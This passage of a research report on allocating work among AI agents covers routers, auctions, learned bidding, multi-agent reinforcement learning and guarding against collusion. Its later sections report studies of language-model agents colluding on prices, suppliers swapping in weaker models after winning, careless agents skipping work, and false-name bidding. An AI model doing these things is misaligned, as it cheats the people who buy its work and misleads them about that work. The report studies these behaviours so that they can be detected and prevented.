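The router always has a low-cost estimate of each model's value, based on results for similar prompts. It can get a better estimate from a small model trained for the purpose. In the mathematics test, that model also reads the first 20 tokens of the candidate's reasoning, and in the retrieval test it reads the documents the candidate has found. The better estimate cut average squared error by about 38% in both tests, but it cost 5.8 times as much as the low-cost one for mathematics and more than 7,000 times as much for retrieval. In the third test, on the EmbedLLM collection of more than 100 models, it cut the error by about a quarter and cost 1.6 times as much.

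The table shows the reward lost by not choosing the best model plus the cost of checking, averaged over a range of prices per check. Lower values are better.

| Method | Mathematics (2 models) | Retrieval (3 models) | EmbedLLM (over 100 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap estimates only | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Check every model | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Check close calls | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
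| Pandora's Router | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

With more than 100 candidates, checking every model did very badly, and that is roughly what an open auction would do if bids took a lot of work to prepare. Even the best method barely improved on the quick estimates with that many candidates. A method that checked only the models whose quick estimates were close to the leader's did almost as well as Weitzman's rule, though Fisch and colleagues gave it the number of checks their own router had chosen. An assigner could start by checking only the models with close estimates and adjust the number of checks with experience.

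A bidder can use the same reasoning to decide when to investigate. Fisch and colleagues consider an agent that can buy the right to a task at a posted price. Suppose this agent is the specialist from before, who values the task at either $10 or nothing and must pay $1 to find out which. At a price of $1, it should accept without checking, because the average value is $5. At $9, it should decline, because checking costs $1 and would gain it only 50 cents on average. Checking is worthwhile only at prices between $2 and $8. An assigner can therefore save bidding costs by announcing the best offer so far, because agents whose likely values are far from that price have no reason to study the task.

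That saving depends on a sensible price. When Fisch and colleagues set the price from the low-effort estimates, investigating raised the agent's profit but made the overall allocation worse. The agent declined overpriced tasks even though it would have done them better than the agent that got them. A central router doesn't have this conflict because it counts everyone's gains and costs.

### Tasks that are hard to specify

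These calculations assume that the agents are bidding on a well-defined task. Construction offers evidence on what buyers do when the task is less clear. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examined private-sector building contracts awarded in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Buyers chose the contractor through negotiation for almost half of the non-residential projects, and did so more often for complex projects than for simple ones.

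Their explanation is that auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few bidders are available. Competitive bidding may also discourage communication. A contractor who spots a flaw in the plans has little reason to mention it before the contract is awarded, and may prefer to charge for the correction afterwards. In a negotiation, the buyer can use the contractor's expertise while the design can still change.

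The data show which method buyers chose, but not what the same building would have cost under the other method. Buyers may also negotiate out of habit or because they like a particular contractor. But private owners spend their own money, which makes it less likely that so many of them chose badly. Separate work by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis supports the same conclusion. They studied contracts that need changes after the award and found that the distortions from private information and market power, the main concerns of auction theory, were much smaller than the cost of adapting the contract.

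The case for negotiation isn't settled, though. Chong, Staropoli and Yvrande-Billon, in *Auction versus Negotiation in Public Procurement*, call the relative efficiency of the two methods a puzzle. Asker and Cantillon, in *Procurement when Price and Quality Matter*, find that scoring auctions give the buyer much of the gain that the best possible mechanism would, while bargaining often does worse than an ordinary efficient auction. They assume the buyer can include quality in the deal, so the disagreement is partly about different tasks. An auction is much less risky for a buyer who can describe and measure quality.

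### When the assigner can't see quality

Suppose the company wants a report on its competitors' products. A careful agent opens every source, and a careless one guesses from a few pages. The careful agent has higher costs, so the lowest bid will probably come from the agent that does the least work. The two reports look alike, and the mistakes may not surface for months.

Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, analysed this problem when suppliers know their own quality but the buyer doesn't. If better quality costs more to supply, the usual auction selects the worst supplier. They found that the best method is often to make each supplier a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn until one accepts.

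For example, suppose each agent's cost is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1, and its work is worth three times its cost. The assigner can't tell the agents apart. It can either offer $1 to any one of them, which every agent would accept, or hold a second-price auction.

| Method | Average value of the work | Average payment | Assigner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer one agent $1 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
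| Auction with 2 agents | $1.00 | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Auction with 3 agents | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Auction with 9 agents | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.10 |

Adding bidders, usually the best way to improve an auction, now makes it worse because the value of the work falls faster than the price. If quality mattered less, so that an extra dollar of cost added only 50 cents of value, the cheapest agent would be the right choice and the auction would select it.

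Some auctions limit the damage by restricting the bids. In 2023, Giuseppe Lopomo, Nicola Persico and Alessandro Villa proposed a second-price auction with a floor price. Agents whose costs are below the floor all bid the floor, and the buyer breaks ties at random. The most careless agent can still win, but it no longer has an advantage over a slightly better one. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) extends the idea to auctions that forbid bids in several ranges, so that price competition stops only where lower costs do a lot of harm to quality. To set the ranges, the buyer has to know how quality varies with cost, which an assigner that has never been able to check its results is unlikely to know.

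### Warning signs in agent tasks

Bug fixes cause few of these problems when good tests cover the bug, because the assigner can pay by result. The following signs suggest that the assigner should be wary of the lowest bid.

| Sign | Example | What goes wrong with bids | A better approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | "Make the checkout page friendlier" | Each agent prices a different job | Have one agent draft a specification, then decide whether to ask for bids |
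| Changing requirements | A prototype that customers comment on every week | The price covers only the first version | Choose an agent directly and pay for actual use, with a spending limit |
| No test of the result | A report on competitors | The agent that does the least work can ask the least | Offer a fixed price to an agent with a good record, and inspect samples |
| Results known only much later | A security review | Payment comes before anyone finds the mistakes | Plant known flaws and count how many the agent finds |

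The comparison with human contractors has limits, and several of them make assigning work easier. A company can have two agents write the same report for a few dollars, while nobody builds an office block twice to compare two builders. It can also run an agent on old tasks with known answers, so it can often measure quality in advance even when it can't judge quality from the new result. Changes are cheaper too. A company pays for some tokens when it sends work back to its own agent, whereas a contractor halfway through a building can demand a high price for any change. An outside supplier could still do the same if it alone held the unfinished work.

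The link between cost and quality is also weaker for AI agents. A small model may cost less because it is efficient, and it may do an easy task just as well. Manelli and Vincent's result applies most directly to agents that save money by skipping sources, tests or reasoning. An assigner can find out which kind it has by checking whether the cheaper agents in a sample did worse.

AI suppliers are in one respect harder to deal with than the suppliers in the model, whose quality is fixed. An AI supplier can win a task with a strong AI model and then do the work with a weaker one, or shorten its reasoning. A generous fixed price doesn't prevent this, because the supplier keeps whatever it saves. The assigner therefore needs to check work occasionally under direct assignment too, and agents need to expect more work if they pass.

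## Let agents learn how to bid

So far, agents have calculated their bids from estimates of their costs and chances of success, which language models often get wrong. Agents can also learn to bid from experience. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives rewards for the results and gradually favours the actions that earn more. If the reward is the profit on each task, an agent can learn what to bid without stating its chance of success.

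This approach suits jobs with several steps, because an agent can't easily calculate what one step is worth. Suppose the software company pays $10 for a fixed bug. One agent can diagnose the bug for $1, another can use the diagnosis to fix it for $2, and both always succeed. Only the fixer delivers something the company will pay for, so it's unclear how much of the $10 to credit to the diagnosis. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

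### Selling a job from step to step

John Holland proposed letting each agent buy the job, improve it and sell it on. According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014), he introduced the idea in 1980 and named it the bucket brigade, after the chains of people who pass water to a fire. His agents were simple rules that took an action when some condition held. Rules whose conditions were met bid some of the credit they had earned. The winners gave their bids to the rules that had acted just before them, and the rule that produced the final output collected the reward.

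In the bug example, the fixer can pay up to $8 for a diagnosed bug, since it will collect $10 and spend $2. If the fixer pays $7, the diagnoser can pay up to $6 for the undiagnosed bug. Over many bugs, these sales pass the value of the final reward back through the chain, one sale at a time.

*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* notes that Holland's version didn't keep the total amount of money constant, which could cause inflation, and that it let some agents profit from actions that harmed the system as a whole. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes two fixes. Jürgen Schmidhuber required every payment to balance, and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" strictly enforced property rights. Even so, nobody had shown that this kind of bidding leads to the best overall plan.

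### When selfish bids produce the best plan

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a proof for a bucket brigade that uses second-price auctions. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's ideal bid is the total reward still to come, after costs, if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. This amount is the agent's optimal Q-value.
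2. If all agents bid their Q-values, the highest bidder is always the best agent to act next, so the series of auctions follows the best plan.
3. Second-price auctions are truthful, so agents would bid their Q-values if winning were worth exactly that much to them.
4. Agents don't know their Q-values, but resale can supply them. The winner receives any immediate reward plus the highest bid in the next auction. If later agents bid their Q-values, this revenue equals the winner's own Q-value.
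5. No agent can then gain by changing only its own bid, so bidding the Q-value is an equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than the usual one for second-price auctions because an agent's revenue now depends on how later agents bid.

The fixer's Q-value for a diagnosed bug is $8, so the diagnoser's Q-value for an undiagnosed one is $7. Suppose a third agent can do the whole job alone for $4.50. It bids $5.50 and loses to the diagnoser, which is the right result because the two-step route gains $7 and working alone gains only $5.50.

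The problem is in the fourth step, where the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. Suppose the only other fixer bids $5 for the diagnosed bug. If the better fixer bids $8, it pays $5, the diagnoser receives $8, and somebody has to supply the missing $3. The better fixer could also bid $100 and still pay $5. The diagnoser would then receive $100, and agents would start paying absurd prices for undiagnosed bugs, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble.

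Their solution is to give every agent an identical copy. Two copies of the better fixer both bid $8, so the winner pays $8, the seller receives $8 and the payments balance. Copies also help rule out some bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth $1 to one agent and $2 to another. If the first bids $100 and the second bids nothing, neither has a reason to change, because the first wins for free and the second would have to pay $100 to win. With a close rival in the auction, an agent that bids $100 risks paying far more than winning is worth to it.

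Chang and colleagues tested this on a row of six positions with a reward only at the far end. Without copies, the agents didn't find the best plan under any of the three payment rules. With copies, they learned fastest when the buyer paid the second-highest bid and the seller received the same amount. Paying sellers the highest bid caused bubbles even with copies, because bids were partly random and two copies didn't always bid the same amount. The agent that moved away from the reward outbid the one that moved towards it.

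### Three ways to pay without copies

Gemp and colleagues adapted this design to language-model agents and dropped the copies, which would leave the winner no profit. An agent's profit from one step is

profit = reward − cost of the work + resale price − purchase price

The reward comes only at the last step, where there is no resale. If the diagnoser buys the bug for $5.50 and sells it for $7, it makes $7 − $1 − $5.50 = $0.50. The fixer makes $10 − $2 − $7 = $1.

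They compared the same three payment rules as Chang and colleagues. The next table applies these rules to the two fixers, who value a diagnosed bug at $8 and $5. Under the first-price rule, the better fixer has learned to bid $5.20.

| Payment rule | Fixer pays | Diagnoser receives | Highest bid the diagnoser can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second price | $5.00 | $8.00 | $7.00 |
| Credit-conserving second price | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
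| First price | $5.20 | $5.20 | $4.20 |

The first rule is the only one that lets the diagnoser outbid the agent that works alone, which offers $5.50. But it requires a $3 subsidy from whoever runs the market, and such subsidies can grow without limit. The other two rules balance the budget, but they give the job to the wrong agent and lose $1.50 of the possible $7.00.

A rival whose cost is closer to the first fixer's solves the problem without being an exact copy. If the second fixer's cost were $3 instead of $5, it would value the diagnosed bug at $7. The diagnoser would then receive at least $7 under any of the rules, so it could bid $6 and win. Gemp and colleagues chose first-price auctions for their main experiments because these need no subsidy, while the credit-conserving rule often passes too little money back. Their choice fits the earlier result that first-price auctions waste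 little welfare when rivals are close.

### Learning how far to shade

Under first-price rules, an agent has to learn both what a job is worth to it and how far below that value to bid. In Gemp and colleagues' experiments, the language model that does the work stays fixed. Each agent also has a small neural network that estimates the job's value and picks what share of that value to bid. An agent that estimates a job's value at $8 and picks a share of 0.9 bids $7.20.

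The network learns the value by comparing its estimates with what the agent earns after winning. Gemp and colleagues tried four ways of learning the share:

- **Mirror descent** lowers the share after a win and raises it after a loss. The steps are larger when the job's value is uncertain. With a step size of 0.1, a share of 0.80 moves towards 0.72 after a win and 0.88 after a loss.
- **Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution over the share needed to win, draws one value at random and bids it.
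- **The Bayes-optimal method** uses the same distribution but picks the share with the highest expected profit, weighing a better chance of winning against a smaller margin.
- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)**, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, tries random variations and favours those that earned more than the agent's recent average.

### How many rivals each step needs

Gemp and colleagues simulated a network of translators to see how much competition a chain needs. Each agent could translate between one pair of languages, and a job earned $1 when it reached its target language. Translating French directly into English cost 50 cents, but going through Spanish cost 2 cents, so the market had to find the cheaper route.

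With one agent per language pair, many jobs had only one possible buyer. Under second-price rules that buyer paid nothing, and the platform had to add as much as 88 cents to pay the seller. Under the credit-conserving rule the seller received nothing, and under first-price rules the buyer learned to bid almost nothing. Sellers could no longer cover their costs and dropped out. Their exit left other steps with a single buyer, and prices fell there too, until the whole chain failed.

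When each pair had two agents, whose costs could be up to 50% above or below a typical figure, mirror descent and PPO kept the chain going, but Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal method struggled. Even when Thompson sampling has correctly estimated the share it needs, about half of its random draws fall below that share, so the better agent keeps losing jobs to a worse one. The Bayes-optimal method tends to bid low, and its losses only confirm its predictions, so it stops learning before it finds the right bid.

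With four agents per pair, all the methods reached high success rates. The number of agents alone may not be enough in other markets, since the costs here were fairly close together. An assigner with only two suppliers per step should be more careful about which algorithm the suppliers use, although it can't choose the algorithm for outside suppliers.

### Tests with language models

For the first test with language models, Gemp and colleagues built a research task called News Market. They invented 1,000 corporate scandals, so that no model could answer from memory, and divided 4,000 documents among an encyclopaedia, technical journals, news media and social media. Two agents competed to search each source, one using narrow queries and the other using broad ones. Other agents wrote the final answer. A question could require several searches, because one document might contain the name needed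 to find the next.

A second test used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two of ten paragraphs. Ten agents could each read one paragraph, and three others competed to write the answer. In both tests, every agent in the market used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The baseline was a single controller that searched or read, reasoned about the result and chose its next step. Costs are in cents per task.

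| Method | News Market: correct | News Market: cost | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| Controller, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |

In News Market, the best version of the market came within about 5 points of the stronger model's accuracy at a tenth of the cost. It was 25 points more accurate than the controller running the same model, but cost about three times as much. On HotpotQA, it only matched that controller's accuracy and cost about eight times as much.

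Most of the extra cost came from a central assessor, a separate language model that read the job so far at each step and scored every agent's likely usefulness from 0 to 10. The bidding networks used these scores and didn't read the text. The assessor accounted for nearly half of the market's cost in News Market and about 94% in HotpotQA. Without it, the HotpotQA agents cost 0.019 cents per task, less than half as much as the controller.

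The assessor also makes it harder to tell what the bidding contributed. In News Market, the assessor's instructions already contained much of the plan. It was supposed to score the answer-writing agents at 0 or 1 until the necessary facts were in place and at 8 or more afterwards, and to give high scores to any search agent that could find a missing fact. A simple program could have given each step to the agent with the highest score. Gemp and colleagues didn't report a comparison with such a program, so the 25-point gain may come largely from the assessor and the specialised search prompts.

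The choice of learning algorithm mattered a great deal. PPO kept up with mirror descent early in training, but its agents later bid too little. Suppose an agent has been making an average profit of 50 cents, and stronger bids from rivals now leave only 20 cents for the winner. If the agent raises its bid, it earns less than its average when it wins and nothing when it loses. Under PPO, both results push the agent to bid less. Mirror descent avoids this because it adjusts the share based only on whether the agent won.

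PPO did succeed on Omni-MATH, the competition problems mentioned earlier. Here the agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some proposed solutions, others checked them and others revised them. A submitter could outbid the checkers or revisers at any point and hand in the current answer, so work continued only when an agent valued it more than stopping.

| Method | Correct | Revisions per problem |
|---|---|---|
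| First answer | 69.2% | 0 |
| Always revise once | 70.5% | 1 |
| Always revise twice | 71.8% | 2 |
| Prompted controller decides | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction decides | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The gain of 2.2 points over the prompted controller is small but statistically significant. It also suggests that bidding may help most in deciding when to stop. However, the auction used a trained value estimator and the controller had only a prompt, so training could explain the difference. Counting only revisions also leaves out the resources the assessor used.

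The design also handles only one step at a time, so agents can't work on parts of a job in parallel, and each agent considers only the profit from its current transaction. Gemp and colleagues left open whether agents that learn to bid might also learn to collude.

### Letting bankruptcy choose the agents

A market can also learn by replacing its agents while keeping each agent's bid fixed. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built such a market from copies of one language model with different instructions. The market's name comes from *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), which proposed that unsuccessful members of a group of models should go bankrupt and wealthy ones produce variants of themselves.

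Each agent in the 2026 system has one prompt that decides when it is eligible to act, another that tells it what to do, a fixed bid and a balance of money. The system works as follows:

1. At each step, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward.
2. Between tasks, every agent pays rent, and any agent whose balance has fallen below zero leaves.
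3. New agents replace the bankrupt ones. Some are variations on the richest agents, and others are corrected versions of agents that failed.
4. A new agent's bid is slightly above the highest competing bid in the first auction it can enter. It therefore wins at least once and gets a trial.

A new agent's bid thus depends on its rivals' bids and contains no estimate of what the agent can do. Information about ability comes later, as agents that pay too much for the results they produce run out of money. Gemp and colleagues point out that these agents don't adjust their bidding to increase their profit.

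Qi and colleagues report that a population of limited agents based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9% on the MATH benchmark across runs, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent without those limits. The population's best run improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. When designing mappings for a computer chip, the economy of agents averaged an energy-delay score of 39.3, where lower is better, against 43.1 for a single agent on the same model.

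Their most informative experiment removed parts of the system one at a time on a set of financial research questions.

| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without variations on successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

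Removing the auctions lowered the average by 4.5 points, while removing either source of new agents lowered it by at least 19. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from improving the agents' instructions, which is also possible under direct assignment, by rewriting the prompts of agents with poor records. But the economy did preserve specialists. When Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to every tool, it spread briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while agents specialised in one tool continued to multiply.

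### Learning to share tasks without prices

Agents with a common owner can learn to divide work without buying or selling anything. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, the whole team receives one reward, such as a bonus for finishing early, and each agent learns which task to take in each situation.

The most common arrangement trains the agents centrally and then lets them act independently. *MAGNNET* (2025), a system for allocating tasks to vehicles, works this way. During training, a program called a critic receives every agent's position, status and task, and estimates how well the team is doing. Each agent observes only its own surroundings and uses the critic's estimates to improve its choices. After training, the developers discard the critic, so the agents need no central coordinator.

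Credit assignment is harder when agents share a team reward than in a market, where an agent that sells its work gets a separate profit for each step. *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 120 papers, describes a "lazy agent" problem, in which some agents do the work and others stay idle. One remedy is to train a program to split the team reward into a share for each agent. *s³* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, avoids the split by comparing the results of whole teams over separate attempts.

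Scale is another difficulty. If each of ten agents can choose among five tasks, there are nearly 10 million combinations, and an eleventh agent multiplies that number by five. A fully central learner has to handle all these combinations. Training each agent separately avoids this, but each agent's teammates then keep changing their behaviour as they learn. Geng and colleagues conclude that large teams benefit from a hierarchy in which managers give goals to smaller groups.

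*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports that methods with centralised training can usually handle at most a few dozen agents. Its method controlled up to 1,000 simulated buildings by training one policy, or decision rule, for each of two building types and using it for every building of that type. Training took under half an hour. Sharing a policy this way works when agents are nearly interchangeable, which is also when they have the least private information for an auction to reveal.

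*Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned policy with an auction, the consensus-based bundle algorithm described earlier. The experiment simulated robot boats working in storms that slowed them down and interrupted their communications. The table gives the average time to finish all the work when half of the tasks were simple information gathering.

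| Method | 12 boats, 50 tasks | 100 boats, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 75.9 | 87.3 |
| Each boat takes its cheapest task | 85.8 | 93.6 |
| Consensus-based auction | 90.5 | 105.3 |
| Central planner, cheapest boat for each task | 101.8 | 91.4 |
| Hungarian algorithm | 109.0 | 99.5 |

The learned policy finished first in both cases, although Lin and colleagues had trained it on teams of no more than 30 boats. The auction did worse because boats had to exchange several rounds of messages, which the storms often blocked. Software agents on a reliable network wouldn't have that problem. The policy had also trained in storms, while the auction's bids came from time estimates that ignored them. The result supports learning from experience over using fixed estimates, but it doesn't show that agents do better without bids.

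### When agents join, leave or fail

AI agents often join and leave a market. *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that multi-agent reinforcement learning still has limited practical use, and gives changing numbers of agents as one reason. Tasks can also come and go, and *PLATO* (2026) notes that researchers rarely handle both kinds of change in one learning system.

*Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) tested two standard algorithms on a small simulated firefighting problem. Rewards fell when agents could become temporarily unavailable, when new fires appeared or when equipment changed, and fell furthest when all three happened. If an agent leaves halfway through a job, the algorithm can't connect its work to the later reward. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which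 removing one agent from a trained team made a task take about 50% longer, and removing two nearly tripled the time.

Varied training can prevent much of this damage. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. Their critic and policy ignored the places of missing drones, so one policy could serve teams of different sizes. They compared a policy trained on teams of one to eight drones with one trained only on teams of five, then let drones fail permanently during missions that began with five.

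As failures became more likely, the policy trained on five drones succeeded much less often, while the one trained on teams of varying size kept a high success rate, even when all but one drone failed almost immediately. Adding failures to the training as well brought no consistent further benefit. Lamenza and colleagues trained each policy only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between these two was large. The drones were identical, which makes it easy for one to take over another's work.

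An owner who trains a team of agents should therefore vary its membership during training and test it with some agents missing. This is harder with outside suppliers, because the assigner can't retrain them or make them share a team reward. A new agent can start bidding without anyone retraining the others, but its arrival changes the prices they have learned to expect. PPO's failure in News Market shows that agents can adapt badly to changing prices even when no one joins or leaves.

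## Guard against collusion, false bids and failures

Agents that learn from their profits can also learn to keep prices high. Suppose the software company auctions one bug fix a day to two outside agents. Each is certain to fix the bug at a cost of $2, and the reserve price is $10. If the agents compete, the price falls to about $2. If both always ask $10 and the company picks one at random, each makes an average profit of $4 a day.

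### Bidding rings

A bidding ring is a group of bidders that agrees to limit competition. Its members may share the work by taking turns winning. The ring can break down if a member cheats. An agent that bids $9.99 out of turn makes nearly $8 at once, but the others will probably go back to competing, which ends everyone's profits.

Cheating is therefore less tempting when the same agents expect to meet again. Let q be the chance that each auction is followed by another with the same bidders. With n agents, sharing the work earns each agent $8/n per auction, or an expected total of $8/(n(1 − q)). This is more than the single $8 gain from cheating if q is above 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 50% for two agents, 80% for five and 90% for ten. In a one-off auction q is zero, so no agent has a reason to keep its promise.

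*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) derives almost the same 50% threshold for two bidders. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) reviews research showing that collusion is easier when bidders are similar and can see one another's behaviour. In an automated market with thousands of auctions a day, q may be close to 1. Even ten agents could then sustain a ring, although they would find it harder to agree on one.

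A bidding ring whose members take turns winning is more stable under second-price rules. For example, the agent whose turn it is bids its real cost of $2, the other bids $10, and the winner is paid $10. The loser can't profit by cheating, because it would have to bid less than $2 to win and would then be paid only $2.

### Algorithms that learn to bid softly

Bidding programs can reach a similar result without any agreement. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible bid, usually chose the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tried another. Neither program had a record of its rival's bids.

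The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in a forward auction for an item worth 1 to each of them. After up to a million auctions per run, the average price was 0.95 under second-price rules but only 0.24 under first-price rules. In the equivalent procurement auction, with a cost of zero and a reserve of 1, the assigner would pay 0.05 under second-price rules and 0.76 under first-price.

The bids stay low because the programs repeat a cycle. Suppose both programs bid 0.30 until one tries 0.35 and starts winning every auction. The other loses, experiments and eventually bids 0.35 too. Each now wins half the time, as before, but pays more. Their estimates of what a 0.30 bid earns still reflect the earlier, better results, so both drift back to it. First-price rules help bring the bids back down because a winner earns most by bidding just one step above its rival. Under second-price rules, a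 winner gains nothing by lowering its bid, and bids rise to the competitive level.

Banchio and Skrzypacz broke the cycle by telling the programs, after each first-price auction, the lowest bid that would have won. Each program could then update its estimate for every bid, including the ones it hadn't made, and learn that 0.30 would now lose. Bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its display advertising auctions to first-price rules in 2019. More sophisticated programs might use it to detect and punish rivals that break from collusion, so an assigner should test this feedback before relying on it.

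Other remedies were weaker. Adding a third program made collusion harder, but the programs colluded again when they put more weight on future profits. A reserve price ruled out the lowest bids but didn't make the programs compete above it. Adding a bidder that bid at random worked better. The two programs then mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, more than the 0.50 that would have earned them the most.

The advantage of second-price rules depends on the bidding program. Rawat varied the auction rules, the number of bidders and the programs' settings together. The table shows how much revenue rose with more bidders, as a share of the average, and how first-price revenue compared with second-price revenue.

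| Bidding program | Effect of more bidders | First price against second price |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 11% | Almost no difference |
| Q-learning, values that vary together | 12% | Slightly lower |
| Contextual bandits | Up to 29% | Lower |
| Budget pacing | 18% to 27% | Higher |

Contextual bandits learn which bid works best in each situation, and budget pacing spreads a fixed budget over many auctions. More bidders raised revenue in every experiment, but the better payment rule depended on the bidding program. The budget-pacing results are probably less relevant to procurement, where suppliers receive money for winning. An assigner that doesn't know how its suppliers bid should look for more suppliers before it changes the payment rule.

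### Collusion between language models

Most of the evidence on collusion among language models comes from sellers that set prices repeatedly, which resembles bidding but isn't the same. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two models told to value future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. With three models the markup was 36%, with four it was 11%, and with five it was 3%. Models that valued only immediate profits charged about the competitive price.

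Using different kinds of bidders can reduce collusion, but using different language models may not. In the same study, pairing a language model with a Q-learning program cut the markup to between 2% and 8%. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that mixing language models changes which seller earns the extra profit but not the average level of collusion. Buying from two model developers therefore does not guarantee competition.

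The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why prices stay high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which models often mentioned the risk of a price war, and rivals tended to lower their prices after a price cut. Owners can strengthen this behaviour without intending to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers automatically rewrote sellers' prompts to increase profit, collusion became more stable and carried over to new markets.

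Language models can also collude as bidders when instructed to. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents lowered their bids together over repeated ten-round games. Their prompts told them to signal with low bids, match a rival's low bid and punish a high one, so the result doesn't show that they would collude unprompted.

### Detecting and limiting collusion

Collusion may appear in the records as asks that rise while computing costs stay the same, or as agents that take turns winning regardless of the task. Neither pattern proves collusion, since two honest agents may take turns because each is busy while the other is free, and Rawat warns that budget pacing can look like collusion. A better test is to invite an extra independent bidder to a random sample of auctions. If the regular bidders ask much less when it takes part, competition is probably weak without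 it.

The assigner's own agent can limit a ring's prices, as it does in a thin market. If it can fix the bug for $3, the two outside agents' average profit from sharing the work falls from $4 to 50 cents. The assigner can also auction a month's bugs at once, which gives ring members more reason to undercut each other. The one that does wins a month of work, and the others can't respond until the next auction.

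Telling agents not to collude is weak protection on its own. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites an experiment in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. An assigner could suspend suppliers after an investigation and send their work to a backup. Tomašev and colleagues argue that such safeguards must be set up in advance, because agents will often act too quickly for people to intervene. An automatic price limit is therefore more useful than a monthly review alone.

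### Prices too low to last

Competition can also push prices below cost. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five firms, each run by a language model, sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each customer bought from the cheapest of three randomly chosen firms.

| Model running the firms | Share that went bankrupt | Final price relative to unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |
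| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |

Most of the Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until they failed, and the survivors then charged more than three times their unit cost. Letting customers compare all five firms made the problem worse. More than 65% of firms then failed, whichever model ran them, even when all five had instructions not to sell below cost.

The simulated firms bought stock in advance and paid daily overheads, so AI suppliers that pay only for the computing they use may be safer. Karten and colleagues also ran each setting only three times. Still, an assigner should check an ask below the known cost of the tokens the task needs. The low price could be a mistake, or the supplier could be taking a loss to drive out its rivals. Giving a second supplier some of the work keeps an alternative available.

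### One owner bidding under several names

An owner can also profit by posing as several bidders. In the earlier two-bug auction with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, X won both bugs and received $3.40, the amount the work would have cost Y.

Now suppose Y registers as two agents, Y1 and Y2, and submits these bids:

| Bidder | Bug 1 alone | Bug 2 alone | Both bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.80 |
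| Y1 | $0.50 | No bid | No bid |
| Y2 | No bid | $0.50 | No bid |

The two false names offer to do the work for $1.00 in total, so they win. Without Y1, the cheapest option would be X for bug 1 and Y2 for bug 2, for a total of $2.50. Y1 therefore receives $2.50 minus Y2's bid of $0.50, which is $2.00. Y2 receives $2.00 by the same calculation. Together they collect $4.00 for work that costs Y $3.40.

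Y makes a profit of 60 cents, the company pays 60 cents more than before, and the work costs 60 cents more than necessary. If Y had submitted a single bid of $1.00 for both bugs, it would still have won, but it would have received only $2.80 and lost 60 cents. The extra names help because the auction treats each one as a separate bidder that saves the company money.

The trick is risky if Y doesn't know the other bids. If X had asked $1.50 for each bug alone, Y would have received $1.50 under each name and lost 40 cents. The trick also fails in a second-price auction for one task, because a second ask from the same owner can only lower the winner's payment or leave it unchanged. Under first-price rules, Y1 and Y2 would receive only the $1.00 they asked for.

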